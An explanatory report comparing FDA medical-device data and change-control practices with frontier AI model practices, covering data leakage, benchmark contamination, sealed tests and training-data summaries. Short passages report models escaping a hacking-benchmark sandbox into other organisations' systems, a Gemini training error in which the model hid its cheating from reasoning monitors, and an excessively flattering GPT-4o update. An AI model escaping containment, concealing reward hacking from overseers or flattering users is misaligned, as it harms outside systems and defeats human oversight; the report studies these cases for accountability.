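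Chance alone can have a similar effect. Suppose the X-ray company tests 20 versions that would each detect 80% of collapsed lungs in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best score on 100 images of collapsed lungs will be about 87% on average, and the company may release that version believing it is better than the others. Versions of one product usually make many of the same mistakes, so the best score would be closer to 80% on average.

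Manufacturers that reuse test data should draw the cases at random from a larger database that keeps growing, and retire cases from outdated equipment. They should set a small, fixed limit on how many times they use each case. Only the team responsible for the regulatory assessment should have access to the cases, while the developers receive summary results. An access log should record who used the data, the test conditions and the summary result. The wider audit trail should include tests that the manufacturer never reported to the FDA. Manufacturers should also report results separately for reused and new cases, since a much higher score on the reused cases would suggest that the device had been tuned to them.

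A manufacturer that holds its own test data also keeps its own log, but an outside custodian can do both. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), which three medical imaging organisations lead from the University of Chicago, has a public collection for developing models and a sealed one for assessing them. *MIDRC-MetricTree* describes the sealed collection's purpose as unbiased assessment and support for regulatory approval. According to *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness*, MIDRC assigns about 80% of patients to the public collection and 20% to the sealed one, and balances the two groups on characteristics such as age and race.

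*MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* explains that MIDRC seals part of each new group of cases it receives for testing. The training data of a model trained on the public collection therefore probably includes cases from the same hospitals as the sealed collection. Sealing keeps the test patients out of the training data, but a test on the sealed cases may not reveal whether a model relies on hospital-specific features, as Zech and colleagues found models can.

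### When one patient is in both sets

Leakage often happens because one patient supplies many images. A brain scan, for example, consists of dozens of slices, and neighbouring slices look almost the same. If a program assigns slices to the training and test sets at random, most patients will end up in both.

*Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* measured how much leakage inflates results. The researchers trained three models to distinguish people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people, dividing the data once by patient and once by slice. Dividing by slice raised test accuracy by 40 to 55 percentage points on the smaller datasets and 25 to 45 on the larger ones.

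The researchers then gave the patients in one dataset random diagnoses, so that the models had nothing real to learn. Accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing, when they divided the data by patient, but 95% when they divided it by slice. The models had probably learned to recognise each person's brain and repeat the label it had in training.

Popular datasets can already contain this mistake. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage* found a 92% overlap between the training and test sets in one version of a well-known collection of eye scans. A later version had no overlap, and models scored much lower on it than published studies had reported. A collection of 27,558 blood cell images for malaria research came from about 200 patient slides. Each filename identifies the slide, but researchers usually divide the images by cell, according to *MalariaNet*.

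Without patient identifiers, nobody can reliably separate test data from training data. *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention* used an Alzheimer's dataset that had none. A search for exact copies found nothing, but 874 of the 960 test slices had a nearly identical slice in the training set. Hospitals that remove names should therefore keep a coded patient number.

Leakage can also happen during data preparation. If the X-ray company fills in missing ages with the average for all 11,000 patients, information from the test set enters the training set. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends calculating such values from training data alone. These findings all concern academic research and don't show that any authorised device has the same fault.

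### Public benchmarks in the training data

Frontier developers compare models on benchmarks, sets of questions or tasks with standard scoring. Many are online, where web crawlers can collect them along with other training data. According to Innolitics, the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper lists contamination, saturation and lack of representativeness as weaknesses of public benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when good models all score near the maximum, so it no longer shows which is better. It is unrepresentative when its questions differ from real use, as a multiple-choice medical exam differs from a conversation with a patient.

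Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five types of contamination by what it takes to prevent them:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct | The training data contain the question, perhaps reworded or translated |
| Derivative | The training data contain the published case report behind the question |
| Temporal | The question asks for a prediction, but the training data include the outcome |
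| Distributional | The question is new but follows a pattern that the model has practised many times |
| Acquired | The model finds the answer during the test, for example on the web |

Keeping the questions private prevents only direct contamination. Acquired contamination depends on what happens during each run of the test, so benchmark designers cannot rule it out in advance. In July 2026, models taking a hacking benchmark, with some safety settings deliberately relaxed, escaped their test environment and broke into other organisations' systems. Accounts differ on whether the models gained access to the answers.

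A benchmark can also lose its independence even if none of its questions enter the training data. If a developer chooses between two data mixtures by comparing the benchmark scores of models trained on them, it is using the benchmark as tuning data. The developer can follow the FDA's approach by listing the decisions it made with each benchmark and using a different benchmark for the final test.

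### How 100 leaked questions change a score

Suppose a model would truly answer 60% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly. If 100 typical questions leaked into its training data and it answers all of them correctly, it gets 100 + 0.6 × 900 = 640 right, and its score is 64%. If *p* is the true score and *f* is the share of questions that leaked, the increase is:

f(1 − p) = 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

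The same leak would add 7 points to a true score of 30%, but only 1 point to a true score of 90%. It can also change the ranking, because a rival model with a true score of 62% and no leaked questions would appear worse. A larger benchmark would not solve the problem. If 1,000 of 10,000 questions leaked, the margin of error would be narrower, but the score would still be 64%.

The developer can remove the leaked questions from the calculation, but only those it finds:

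| Leaked questions removed | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 640 of 1,000 | 64% |
| 50 | 590 of 950 | 62.1% |
| All 100 | 540 of 900 | 60% |

Removing leaked questions can also make the score too low. Well-known questions are more likely to have spread across the web, and they may be easier than the rest. Suppose the model would have answered 80 of the 100 leaked questions correctly without having seen them, along with 520 of the other 900. Its true score is still 60%, but its score without the leaked questions is 57.8%. The developer should publish the scores with and without the leaked questions, and the number of questions it removed.

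### Methods for finding overlap

The simplest way to check for test data in the training data is to search for word sequences from the test, such as any 13 words in a row. This finds exact copies but misses translations and paraphrases. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test questions raised a fairly small model's score to the level of GPT-4. The search can also flag harmless matches, such as a famous quotation, and only someone with access to the training data can run it.

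Benchmark authors can mark their files with a long random code that appears nowhere else. Developers can then exclude any page that contains the code from their training data. A model that can complete the code has probably trained on one of those pages. The code doesn't help if someone posts the questions on a forum without it.

Outsiders can check for contamination by rewriting the test questions, for example by changing names and numbers, and seeing whether the score falls. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare*, by FDA scientists Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025), cites a study in which subtle changes to HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, lowered performance by an average of 39.4% across 51 models. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because a changed question can also be harder. A steady score doesn't rule out contamination either,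 because a model that has memorised the underlying fact may answer both versions correctly.

Other methods look for signs of memorisation in a model's behaviour, such as unusual confidence on questions in their original wording. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), detection methods solved 201 of 335 challenges, or 60%. None could reliably identify which part of a benchmark a developer had used for training.

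Contamination is even harder to detect in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that later reinforcement learning can conceal earlier contamination, and that training an advanced reasoning model on test questions with worked solutions left little detectable evidence. A clean result from an outside test is therefore weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated. The result can also become outdated, because the next web crawl may collect the benchmark, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out.

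### What developers disclose

Developers have the training data and could report much more than outsiders can detect, but few do. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine developers' system cards (the reports that accompany new models), benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. Of the 38 documents in the results, 5% fully described controls against direct contamination, and 21% at least mentioned them. None addressed all five types of contamination. System cards disclosed the least, though each may cover dozens of tests in limited space.

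The percentages are rough because the coders assessed only the first capability score in each document and, on direct contamination, agreed only somewhat more often than chance (kappa = 0.33).

Angulo and colleagues propose that every published score come with a short record. In it, the developer marks each type of contamination as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. For any marked "unknown", the developer explains whether it could not check, did not check or is keeping the answer confidential. Frontier developers could add this record to their documentation now, since it does not require them to publish any training data.

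### A sealed test held by an outside party

The device practice that would carry over most easily is a sealed test set held by an outside party, with a log of every access. It can measure a particular skill without anyone inspecting trillions of tokens or deciding what the whole model is for. The FDA is considering something similar for generative devices. In a discussion paper, it asks whether qualified third parties could maintain sealed datasets, according to the law firm WSGR. Arnold & Porter reports that these parties might also run parts of the assessment.

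Frontier models usually run on the developer's own servers, so when the custodian sends its test questions to the model, the developer receives them too and could store them and train on them. The custodian could run the model on its own machines if the developer agrees to hand it over. Otherwise, the custodian needs a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the questions, and should retire each question after a few uses. It should also block the model's web access, or check afterwards what the model looked up.

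An entry in the custodian's log might read: "Test MED-04; 500 questions, second use; model M3, version 3.1, web access off; run 9 June 2026; result released to developer: 71%, margin of error 4 points; questions released: none." The log should include every run, so a developer cannot test 20 versions and publish only the best result. If the developer changes the model before release, it should explain the difference, as the FDA asks device makers to do, or repeat the test with new questions.

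A sealed test still needs questions that the model could not have learned from other sources. The custodian can base them on unpublished material or on events after the developer stopped collecting data. The FDA's preference for different test sites has no exact equivalent, but the custodian can hire question writers who have not worked for the developer or its data suppliers. This costs more than downloading a public benchmark, and the custodian has to keep paying for new questions as it retires old ones.

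## Planning and recording changes to data and models

A score on a sealed test applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Once the developer retrains the model on newer data, neither the score nor the data record fully describes what people are using. Device makers have the same problem, and the FDA lets them agree in advance which changes they may make and how they will test those changes.

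### When a device change needs a new submission

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Most hardware does, but manufacturers usually want to keep improving AI software.

The manufacturer of a 510(k) device needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to the intended use. The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs a supplement to the original file. Manufacturers document smaller changes in their own quality systems. If the X-ray company corrects a spelling mistake in a menu, it only has to keep a record. It would probably need a new submission to retrain the model on 5,000 new images, because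 the software may start to miss some collapsed lungs that it used to find.

With a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a company can change a device without filing a new submission for each change the plan describes. The company submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both together. The plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a submission.

### What a change control plan contains

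Under the FDA's guidance, a plan has three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA wants a small number of changes, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer also states how often it will make them, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The X-ray company might list retraining on new images to find more collapsed lungs, and accepting images from two more scanner models. All changes must stay within the device's intended use.

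The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four components:

| Component | What the X-ray company could commit to |
|---|---|
| Data management | Collect 3,000 new images from five hospitals, label them by the original method, and reserve two of the hospitals for testing |
| Retraining | Start when all 3,000 images are ready, and leave the model's design unchanged |
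| Performance evaluation | Show that the detection rate has risen and that false alarms have not risen by more than 1 percentage point |
| Update procedures | Tell users what has changed, revise the instructions, track complaints by version, and state when to restore the old version |

The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If the X-ray company compared it only with the latest version and allowed a loss of 3 points each time, five updates could make the software 15 points worse than the one the FDA reviewed. The comparison with the original limits the total loss to 3 points.

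If a change fails its test, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. It may test again if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted file. This exception is reasonable, but a team that wants to release an update has an incentive to find such a cause, so the record should include the first result and the evidence for that cause.

The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. The retrained X-ray model might work well on the old scanners but badly on the new ones. The company would miss this if it tested the retrained model only on the old scanners, and the new scanners only with the old model.

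Manufacturers may skip a planned change, but if they make it, they must follow the protocol. A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek to have it seized. Most changes to the plan itself need a new submission.

### Changes inside and outside a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original. The manufacturer collects data, retrains the model, and finds fewer false alarms and a sensitivity within the margin, so it can release this version without a new submission.

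In another version of the example, retraining doesn't improve either measure, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this. The plan has no methods for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission, even though it followed the plan in retraining the model.

An unlisted change stays outside the plan even if it tests well. In another example, a manufacturer of software that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays uses the same images to train a model that detects collapsed lungs. The manufacturer needs a new submission even though the new model is just as accurate. A manufacturer also needs a new submission if it makes a listed change to ventilator software but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol.

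### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use these plans. Of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, 43 (5.4%) had one, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), a news report on research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues. Another study, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found plans for 28 (16.7%) of 168 devices authorised in 2024. If both counts were right, only 15 devices authorised in 2023 and 2025 combined would have had plans, so the researchers probably identified devices or plans differently.

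Dabek's team also checked what manufacturers reported about their plans. It found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a method of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. The FDA may have seen the missing parts in confidential files. Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers to using them are still unidentified. One barrier may be that a manufacturer has to know what it will want to change before it has sold the product.

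### An update to lung software

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update under a PCCP to Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The first version used only CT scans. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and uses the old model if any of these is missing. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer, IMVARIA.

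The company tested both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom were in the training data. Its plan required evidence that the new version was less than 10 percentage points worse than the old one. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, or three more correct answers among the 83 patients with the disease. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%, or three more correct answers among the other 217. The 95% interval for the change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, so the new version passed, but the test didn't show that it was better.

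The company followed the procedure, but its pass mark was lenient. A true fall in sensitivity from 41% to 32% would have been within the margin. Both versions found only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still good. The patients' records date from 2005 to 2018, and the company had already used them to test the first version. Reusing them once is a modest risk, but if the company keeps testing on the same patients, it will learn less each time about how the software performs on current patients.

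### Changes under European law

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after sale do not count if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical file. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be, and treats the FDA's plans as the most developed model to follow.

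EU device law has no equivalent concept. Notified bodies oversee changes mainly through the manufacturer's quality system. The EU's guidance on "significant" changes, MDCG 2020-3, covers only devices that remain on sale under certificates that predate the current regulations. Under MDCG 2025-6, manufacturers judge each change under both the AI Act and the MDR. The X-ray company could therefore avoid a new AI Act assessment by planning its retraining in advance, but still need to involve its notified body under the MDR.

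The transition rules exempt devices already on sale until their design changes significantly, so a manufacturer could avoid the data requirements by leaving an old model unchanged, even if newer data would make it safer.

### Monitoring after release

The FDA expects manufacturers with a PCCP to monitor safety and performance as they make changes. It suggests they consider how to link adverse events to particular updates, detect worse results in particular groups of patients, and track wrong diagnoses that don't meet the legal definition of an adverse event. A manufacturer that records complaints only by product name could not tell whether the complaints began with the latest update.

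The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper suggests it might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring. If it does, it will have to decide what kind of monitoring is enough. Innolitics lists the methods under consideration. Manufacturers could repeat the original benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, or watch for drift, a gradual change in the data or the results. The FDA also asks whether AI agents could do some of this work.

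Innolitics supports the exchange, arguing that a study before sale covers only one version and one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring finds failures nobody predicted. It adds that expensive studies can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Innolitics sells services to device makers and would benefit from a cheaper route to market, but its point about unpredicted failures is sound.

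Monitoring is much worse at catching rare, serious errors. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations and holds 100,000 conversations a month. If clinicians review a random 500 each month, they will take 20 months on average to see the first dangerous answer. By then, about 200 patients will have received one. Reviewers can find such errors sooner if they concentrate on conversations about chest pain or drug doses. The FDA would still need evidence before sale that serious errors are rare, because monitoring can reveal them only after they have reached patients.

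### When the model underneath a device changes

The discussion paper also covers devices built on another company's general-purpose model. If the X-ray company sends its images to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can change that model, and the device may then behave differently without the X-ray company having chosen or tested the change. The FDA asks how manufacturers should control such changes and suggests that they could repeat the benchmarks used before sale, possibly under a PCCP.

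A PCCP fits this case poorly because its author has to describe changes that another company will choose. The X-ray company could instead plan to keep using the old version while it tests the new one on a fixed set of images, and to switch only if the new one passes. This works only if the developer announces updates and keeps the old version available. Developers could use the master files that the FDA is considering to commit to giving notice of updates.

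Innolitics suggests running a fixed test every night to catch unannounced changes. The device maker should compare individual answers as well as the overall score. If an update corrects 20 answers and makes 20 others wrong, the score stays the same even though the device now gives different answers for 40 patients. Some language models give different answers to the same question on different runs, so the device maker first needs to measure how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

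### What frontier developers record and tell customers

When frontier developers release a major model, they usually publish a report on its testing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, covers training, safeguards, monitoring after launch and tests for dangerous abilities. Smaller updates often come with only short release notes that don't tell customers which data the developer added or removed. A useful record of an update would list the old and new versions, the datasets and filters that differ, the reason for the change, the test results and the person who approved it.

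Many developers let business customers choose a dated version of a model, a practice called version pinning. They may automatically move customers who choose a general product name to a newer model. Pinning gives a device maker time to test, but developers eventually retire pinned versions. Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and an FDA review of a 510(k) often takes longer than that. A pinned model may also behave differently if the developer changes the safety filters or instructions around it. The device maker's contract with the developer should therefore cover changes to the filters and instructions as well as to the model.

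### The EU's compute threshold

The EU also has a test for when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission set an indicative threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. If that model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a company that used more than 10²⁵ to modify it would count as the provider of a new model. The company's documentation duties would cover only the modification, including any new training data.

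If the modifying company doesn't know how much computing power the original developer used, it can use a third of the Act's general thresholds, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models. If the original developer keeps training its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the developer has to keep its documentation up to date.

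Companies can apply this threshold easily, but it is a poor guide to whether a change matters. In the subliminal learning experiments described earlier, a model gave harmful answers to some neutral questions after a small amount of training on number sequences generated by another model. That training would have fallen far below the threshold. The FDA's test, whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, is harder to apply but directly addresses whether the change matters. A frontier developer can use the threshold to determine its legal duties, but it should document any modification that changes the model's behaviour.

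### A training error that Google measured

Changes can also happen by mistake during training. Google disclosed such a case when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. The disclosure is in a safety account that *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces. In one training run, a penalty meant to discourage the model from taking improper shortcuts was accidentally applied to its written reasoning as well. The model could therefore avoid the penalty by taking a shortcut without mentioning it.

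*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's report. During training, the model used words associated with cheating 61% less often, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a good measure of total cheating, then for every 100 cases at the start of training, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Anyone who monitored only the model's reasoning would have thought it was cheating less.

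Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. However, both findings come from few runs. Google says the run with the error was small and not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a released model.

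The case resembles a deviation from a device maker's protocol. Google measured the error's effect and published the result, but a device maker would also need a record from the time of the error. For a frontier model, the record should state which runs and datasets the error affected, when someone noticed it, whether any released model or later training data came from those runs, and what the developer did next. The developer should record such errors even if the affected model is never released, because another team may reuse its outputs as training data.

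### An example: a plan for a yearly data refresh

The developer with the ten-trillion-token corpus from the provenance section could adapt a PCCP for its own use. Its model knows little about recent events, so the developer plans to train it further on newer text once a year. The limits below are illustrative:

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Allowed changes | Replace up to 15% of the tokens with newer text from the same kinds of sources, using the same filters |
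| Changes that need a new plan | New kinds of data, such as health records; new filters or reinforcement learning tasks; a larger model |
| Limits on the data | No language loses more than a tenth of its tokens; every new dataset has a complete register entry |
| Fixed tests | Sealed tests of general knowledge, medical information, Yoruba and refusal of dangerous requests, with 2,000 questions each; a separate hacking test |
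| Pass marks | On each sealed test, the 95% interval for the change in score stays above −2 points, compared with both the original and the latest version; on the hacking test, the upper end of the interval stays below 40% |
| If a test fails | Record the result and do not release the model |
| Notice | Tell customers 90 days ahead and keep the old version available for a year |
| Rollback | Restore the old version within 24 hours if reviewers find serious errors in more than 20 of 2,000 conversations sampled in a month |

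To apply the pass mark, the developer counts the questions on which the two versions differ. If *b* is the number that only the old version answered correctly, *c* the number that only the new version did, and *n* the total, the change in score and its approximate 95% interval are:

(c − b)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

Suppose that the medical test has 2,000 questions, and that the old version alone answers 98 of them correctly and the new version alone answers 82. The score has fallen by 0.8 points, with an interval from −2.1 to +0.5. The new version fails because the interval includes losses of more than 2 points. With 4,000 questions and the same proportions, the lower end would be −1.7 and the new version would pass. The developer should therefore choose the number of questions in advance, and not add more until it gets the result it wants.

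The rollback rule could also miss a real increase in errors. If serious errors normally occur in 0.5% of conversations, reviewers would expect about 10 in the monthly sample, and chance alone would almost never produce more than 20. But if the refresh doubled the error rate to 1%, they would find more than 20 in only about 44% of months. A lower threshold would catch the increase sooner but cause more false alarms.

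The developer also has to keep the original model working for as long as the plan lasts. The organisation that holds the sealed tests will replace old questions, and the comparison is fair only if both versions answer the new ones.

### Abilities that the plan does not list

The plan works best for abilities that the developer already measures. In the FDA's patient monitoring example, the manufacturer noticed that the model could predict instability. It needed a new submission because it wanted to advertise this ability, and the FDA could review a single, well-defined claim. A frontier model can gain an ability that matters even if the developer never advertises it. Moonshot, for instance, found that its model became better at hacking as the company scaled up post-training. A developer whose plan had no hacking test could have released that model because it met every pass mark.

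Tests can also miss less dangerous changes. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI later acknowledged that its release tests had not specifically measured flattery.

A developer can reduce the problem by having people spend a set amount of time looking for new abilities before each release, and by stopping the release if they find one that the plan doesn't cover. The search may still miss some abilities. If the release is stopped, someone has to decide whether it can go ahead. The FDA does this for devices, but no authority in the EU or the United States has this role for frontier models. The developer would therefore have to give the decision to an outside reviewer or to staff who don't answer to the team releasing the model.

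The plan covers only modest updates, and frontier developers often replace the whole model instead. A larger model with a new design and new post-training falls outside the plan, so the developer might use the plan once before having to write another. A developer also cannot roll back a model whose weights it has published, since anyone who downloaded them can keep using that version. Before releasing an open model's weights, the developer therefore has to do all the testing that the rollback rule would otherwise support.

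## Writing the public summary of the training data

Most of the records described so far stay inside the company or go to a regulator. The public sees only a summary, which the developer writes from its source register, leaving out trade secrets and private details. Device summaries are mainly for people deciding whether to rely on a product, while the EU's summary for general-purpose models is mainly for people whose work or personal data may be in the training set. Each therefore omits facts that the other includes.

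### What device makers publish

The FDA posts a summary of the evidence behind most of its marketing authorisations. For a 510(k), the manufacturer either writes this summary or promises to send information to anyone who asks. By regulation, the summary must be detailed enough to show why the product is substantially equivalent to an older one. A manufacturer can often show this without describing its training data.

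The FDA's January 2025 draft recommends a much fuller summary, including the size and source of the development and test data and the demographic characteristics of both datasets and of the intended patients. The manufacturer should also compare the datasets with the inputs it expects in real use and explain how it kept the test data independent. It may leave out trade secrets, confidential commercial information and anything that identifies a patient.

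The draft also covers labelling, which means the instructions and other material that reach users with the product. For the development data, the FDA wants the labelling to give the source, study sites, sample size, demographic distribution and the criteria or expertise behind the reference standard. It also wants the labelling to state known limitations, including those too minor for a formal warning. For example, when the software suggests a rare form of a disease as a diagnosis, the doctor should know if the training data included only a few patients with that form.

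One way to present all this is a model card, a short structured description of a model. Appendix E of the draft contains an example, which manufacturers don't have to follow. The example starts with the product's name, version and intended use, then covers performance, gaps in the data and risks, and ends with the development data. The FDA based this order on research into what non-technical readers find useful.

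The FDA also completed a card for an imaginary product that screens heart recordings for "Disease X". The card states that the training data came from 30,000 patients in two hospital networks, and warns that only 10% of participants were under 40. It omits the training patients' race and sex, and the heart-wall thickness of 15 millimetres that defines the disease. Those details appear elsewhere in the sample summary, but no part of it gives the years when the hospitals collected the data.

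The sample summary also shows why percentages need counts beside them. It gives a detection rate of 83.6% for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, who make up 0.3% of the 25,000 test patients, or 75 people. If 20% of them have the disease, as among all the test patients, that rate is based on 15 patients. If the software had found the disease in 13 of the 15, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 62% to 96%. The FDA left the intervals blank because the product is fictitious, but it tells manufacturers to include them.

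### How much the device summaries contain

The summaries that manufacturers have published contain far less. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, recorded which facts the summaries included for 691 devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* did much the same for the 168 devices authorised in 2024.

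For Europe, *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) examined 14 radiology products with a CE mark. It searched the companies' websites, their published research and the EU's device database for answers to 55 questions about each product. A full answer earned one point and a partial answer half a point. The median product earned 29.1% of the possible points, and scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%.

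| Share of products reporting | 691 US devices, to July 2023 | 168 US devices, 2024 | 14 European products, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 46.7% | Not studied | 36% |
| Sites or locations | 18.4% | Not studied | 36% |
| Patient characteristics | 4.5% | 45.8% | 21% |

The columns measure slightly different things. The European figures are for training data. Most of the samples in Lin and colleagues' study were probably test sets, since the median size was only 300, although their abstract calls this "training sample size". The 45.8% for 2024 includes summaries that reported only patients' sex. Only 15.5% reported race or ethnicity, though that is well above the 3.6% that an earlier review found for devices authorised through 2023.

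Half of the 14 European products had no public information about their training data, and only three had collection dates. One researcher did all the scoring and spent no more than ten minutes on each company's website, so the scoring may have missed some information. Fehr and colleagues reply that few hospitals or patients would search for longer. OPEN MINDS's *Half Of 24 FDA-Approved Clinical AI Or Machine Learning Devices* reports that 12 of 24 devices for people with dementia also lacked information about their training or validation data.

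Reporting on test sites has improved. In 2021 Wu and colleagues read 130 FDA summaries by hand, noting how many sites took part in each test and whether the test was prospective, meaning the researchers planned it before collecting the data. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to extract the same facts from 1,227 summaries. The share that mentioned more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%, while the share with prospective tests stayed at about 10%. The model's multi-site labels matched those of Wu's team in 86% of cases, so the exact figures are uncertain. Part of the rise may come from manufacturers mentioning sites they would once have left out.

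### The file behind the summary

Regulators and customers may have seen information that the public documents leave out, as Fehr and colleagues acknowledge about the companies they scored. The X-ray company, for example, could send the FDA the hospitals' names, the collection dates and a full table of patients' ages, then publish only "9,000 chest X-rays from two hospitals".

But readers can't tell a company that is withholding a good record from one that never kept one. The X-ray company could solve this without revealing anything confidential by adding a line such as "Hospital names and collection dates: submitted to the FDA, not public." Frontier developers could do the same for facts they have given to the European Commission.

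Some rules require disclosure to customers but not to the public. In December 2023, the US health department's office for health information technology finalised a rule requiring makers of certified patient record software to give hospitals "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supplied, including the criteria for choosing the training data and how well the data represented different patients. The office proposed removing this requirement in December 2025, so anyone relying on it will need to check whether it still applies.

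Disclosure to hospitals also helps only if they use it, for example by comparing the ages of the patients in the training data with those of their own patients. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites survey data in which 47.4% of hospitals did not assess the accuracy of their AI tools and 51.4% had no procedure for assessing bias.

### The EU template, field by field

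The EU requirement to publish a summary of training content also applies to providers of open models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the minimum the summary must contain. The summary has to cover all stages of training, from pretraining to post-training. The Commission mainly wants to help people exercise their legal rights, especially over copyright and personal data, but it also expects researchers and companies that build on the model to use the summary.

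The developer with the ten-trillion-token corpus from the provenance section would begin with its own name, the model version and any general-purpose model it had modified. It would then describe the languages in the data and give the latest month in which it obtained any. For each type of data, it would choose one of three sizes:

| Type | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
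| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio or video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

The corpus has exactly 10 trillion tokens, which puts it in the medium band. The same band covers a corpus of 2 billion tokens, which is 5,000 times smaller. If the developer had counted the licensed text three times because it was used three times in training, the corpus would have fallen in the large band. But the Commission wants the size after processing and before training, so repeats don't count.

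The next part of the template covers the sources. Assuming that the developer took its code from a public dataset, it would report the following:

| Part of the corpus | What the developer must publish | What it can keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawl, 7 trillion tokens | The crawler's name, purpose and behaviour; the period of collection; the kinds of site; the largest 10% of domains | The other domains, individual pages and the amount from each domain |
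| Licensed text, 1 trillion | That it has licensed text | The publishers, titles and amounts |
| Code, 1 trillion | The dataset's name and a link, if the dataset is "large" | Individual repositories |
| Synthetic text, 0.8 trillion | The names of generating models that are on the market, and a description of any others | The prompts and the amount |
| User conversations, 0.2 trillion | That it trained on conversations with its AI | The number of users and conversations |

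A public dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of that type used for training. If the developer also bought data from a broker without a licence from the rightsholders, it has to name the dataset only if its use is already publicly known. Otherwise, a general description is enough. The developer never has to reveal what share of the corpus came from each source, because the Commission treats the exact mixture as commercially sensitive.

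In the last part, the developer describes how it respected website owners' opt-outs from text and data mining, and how it removed illegal content such as child abuse images. The template doesn't cover decisions about which legal material to keep, so Moonshot, for example, would probably not have to mention that it removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data.

### What a rightsholder can find out

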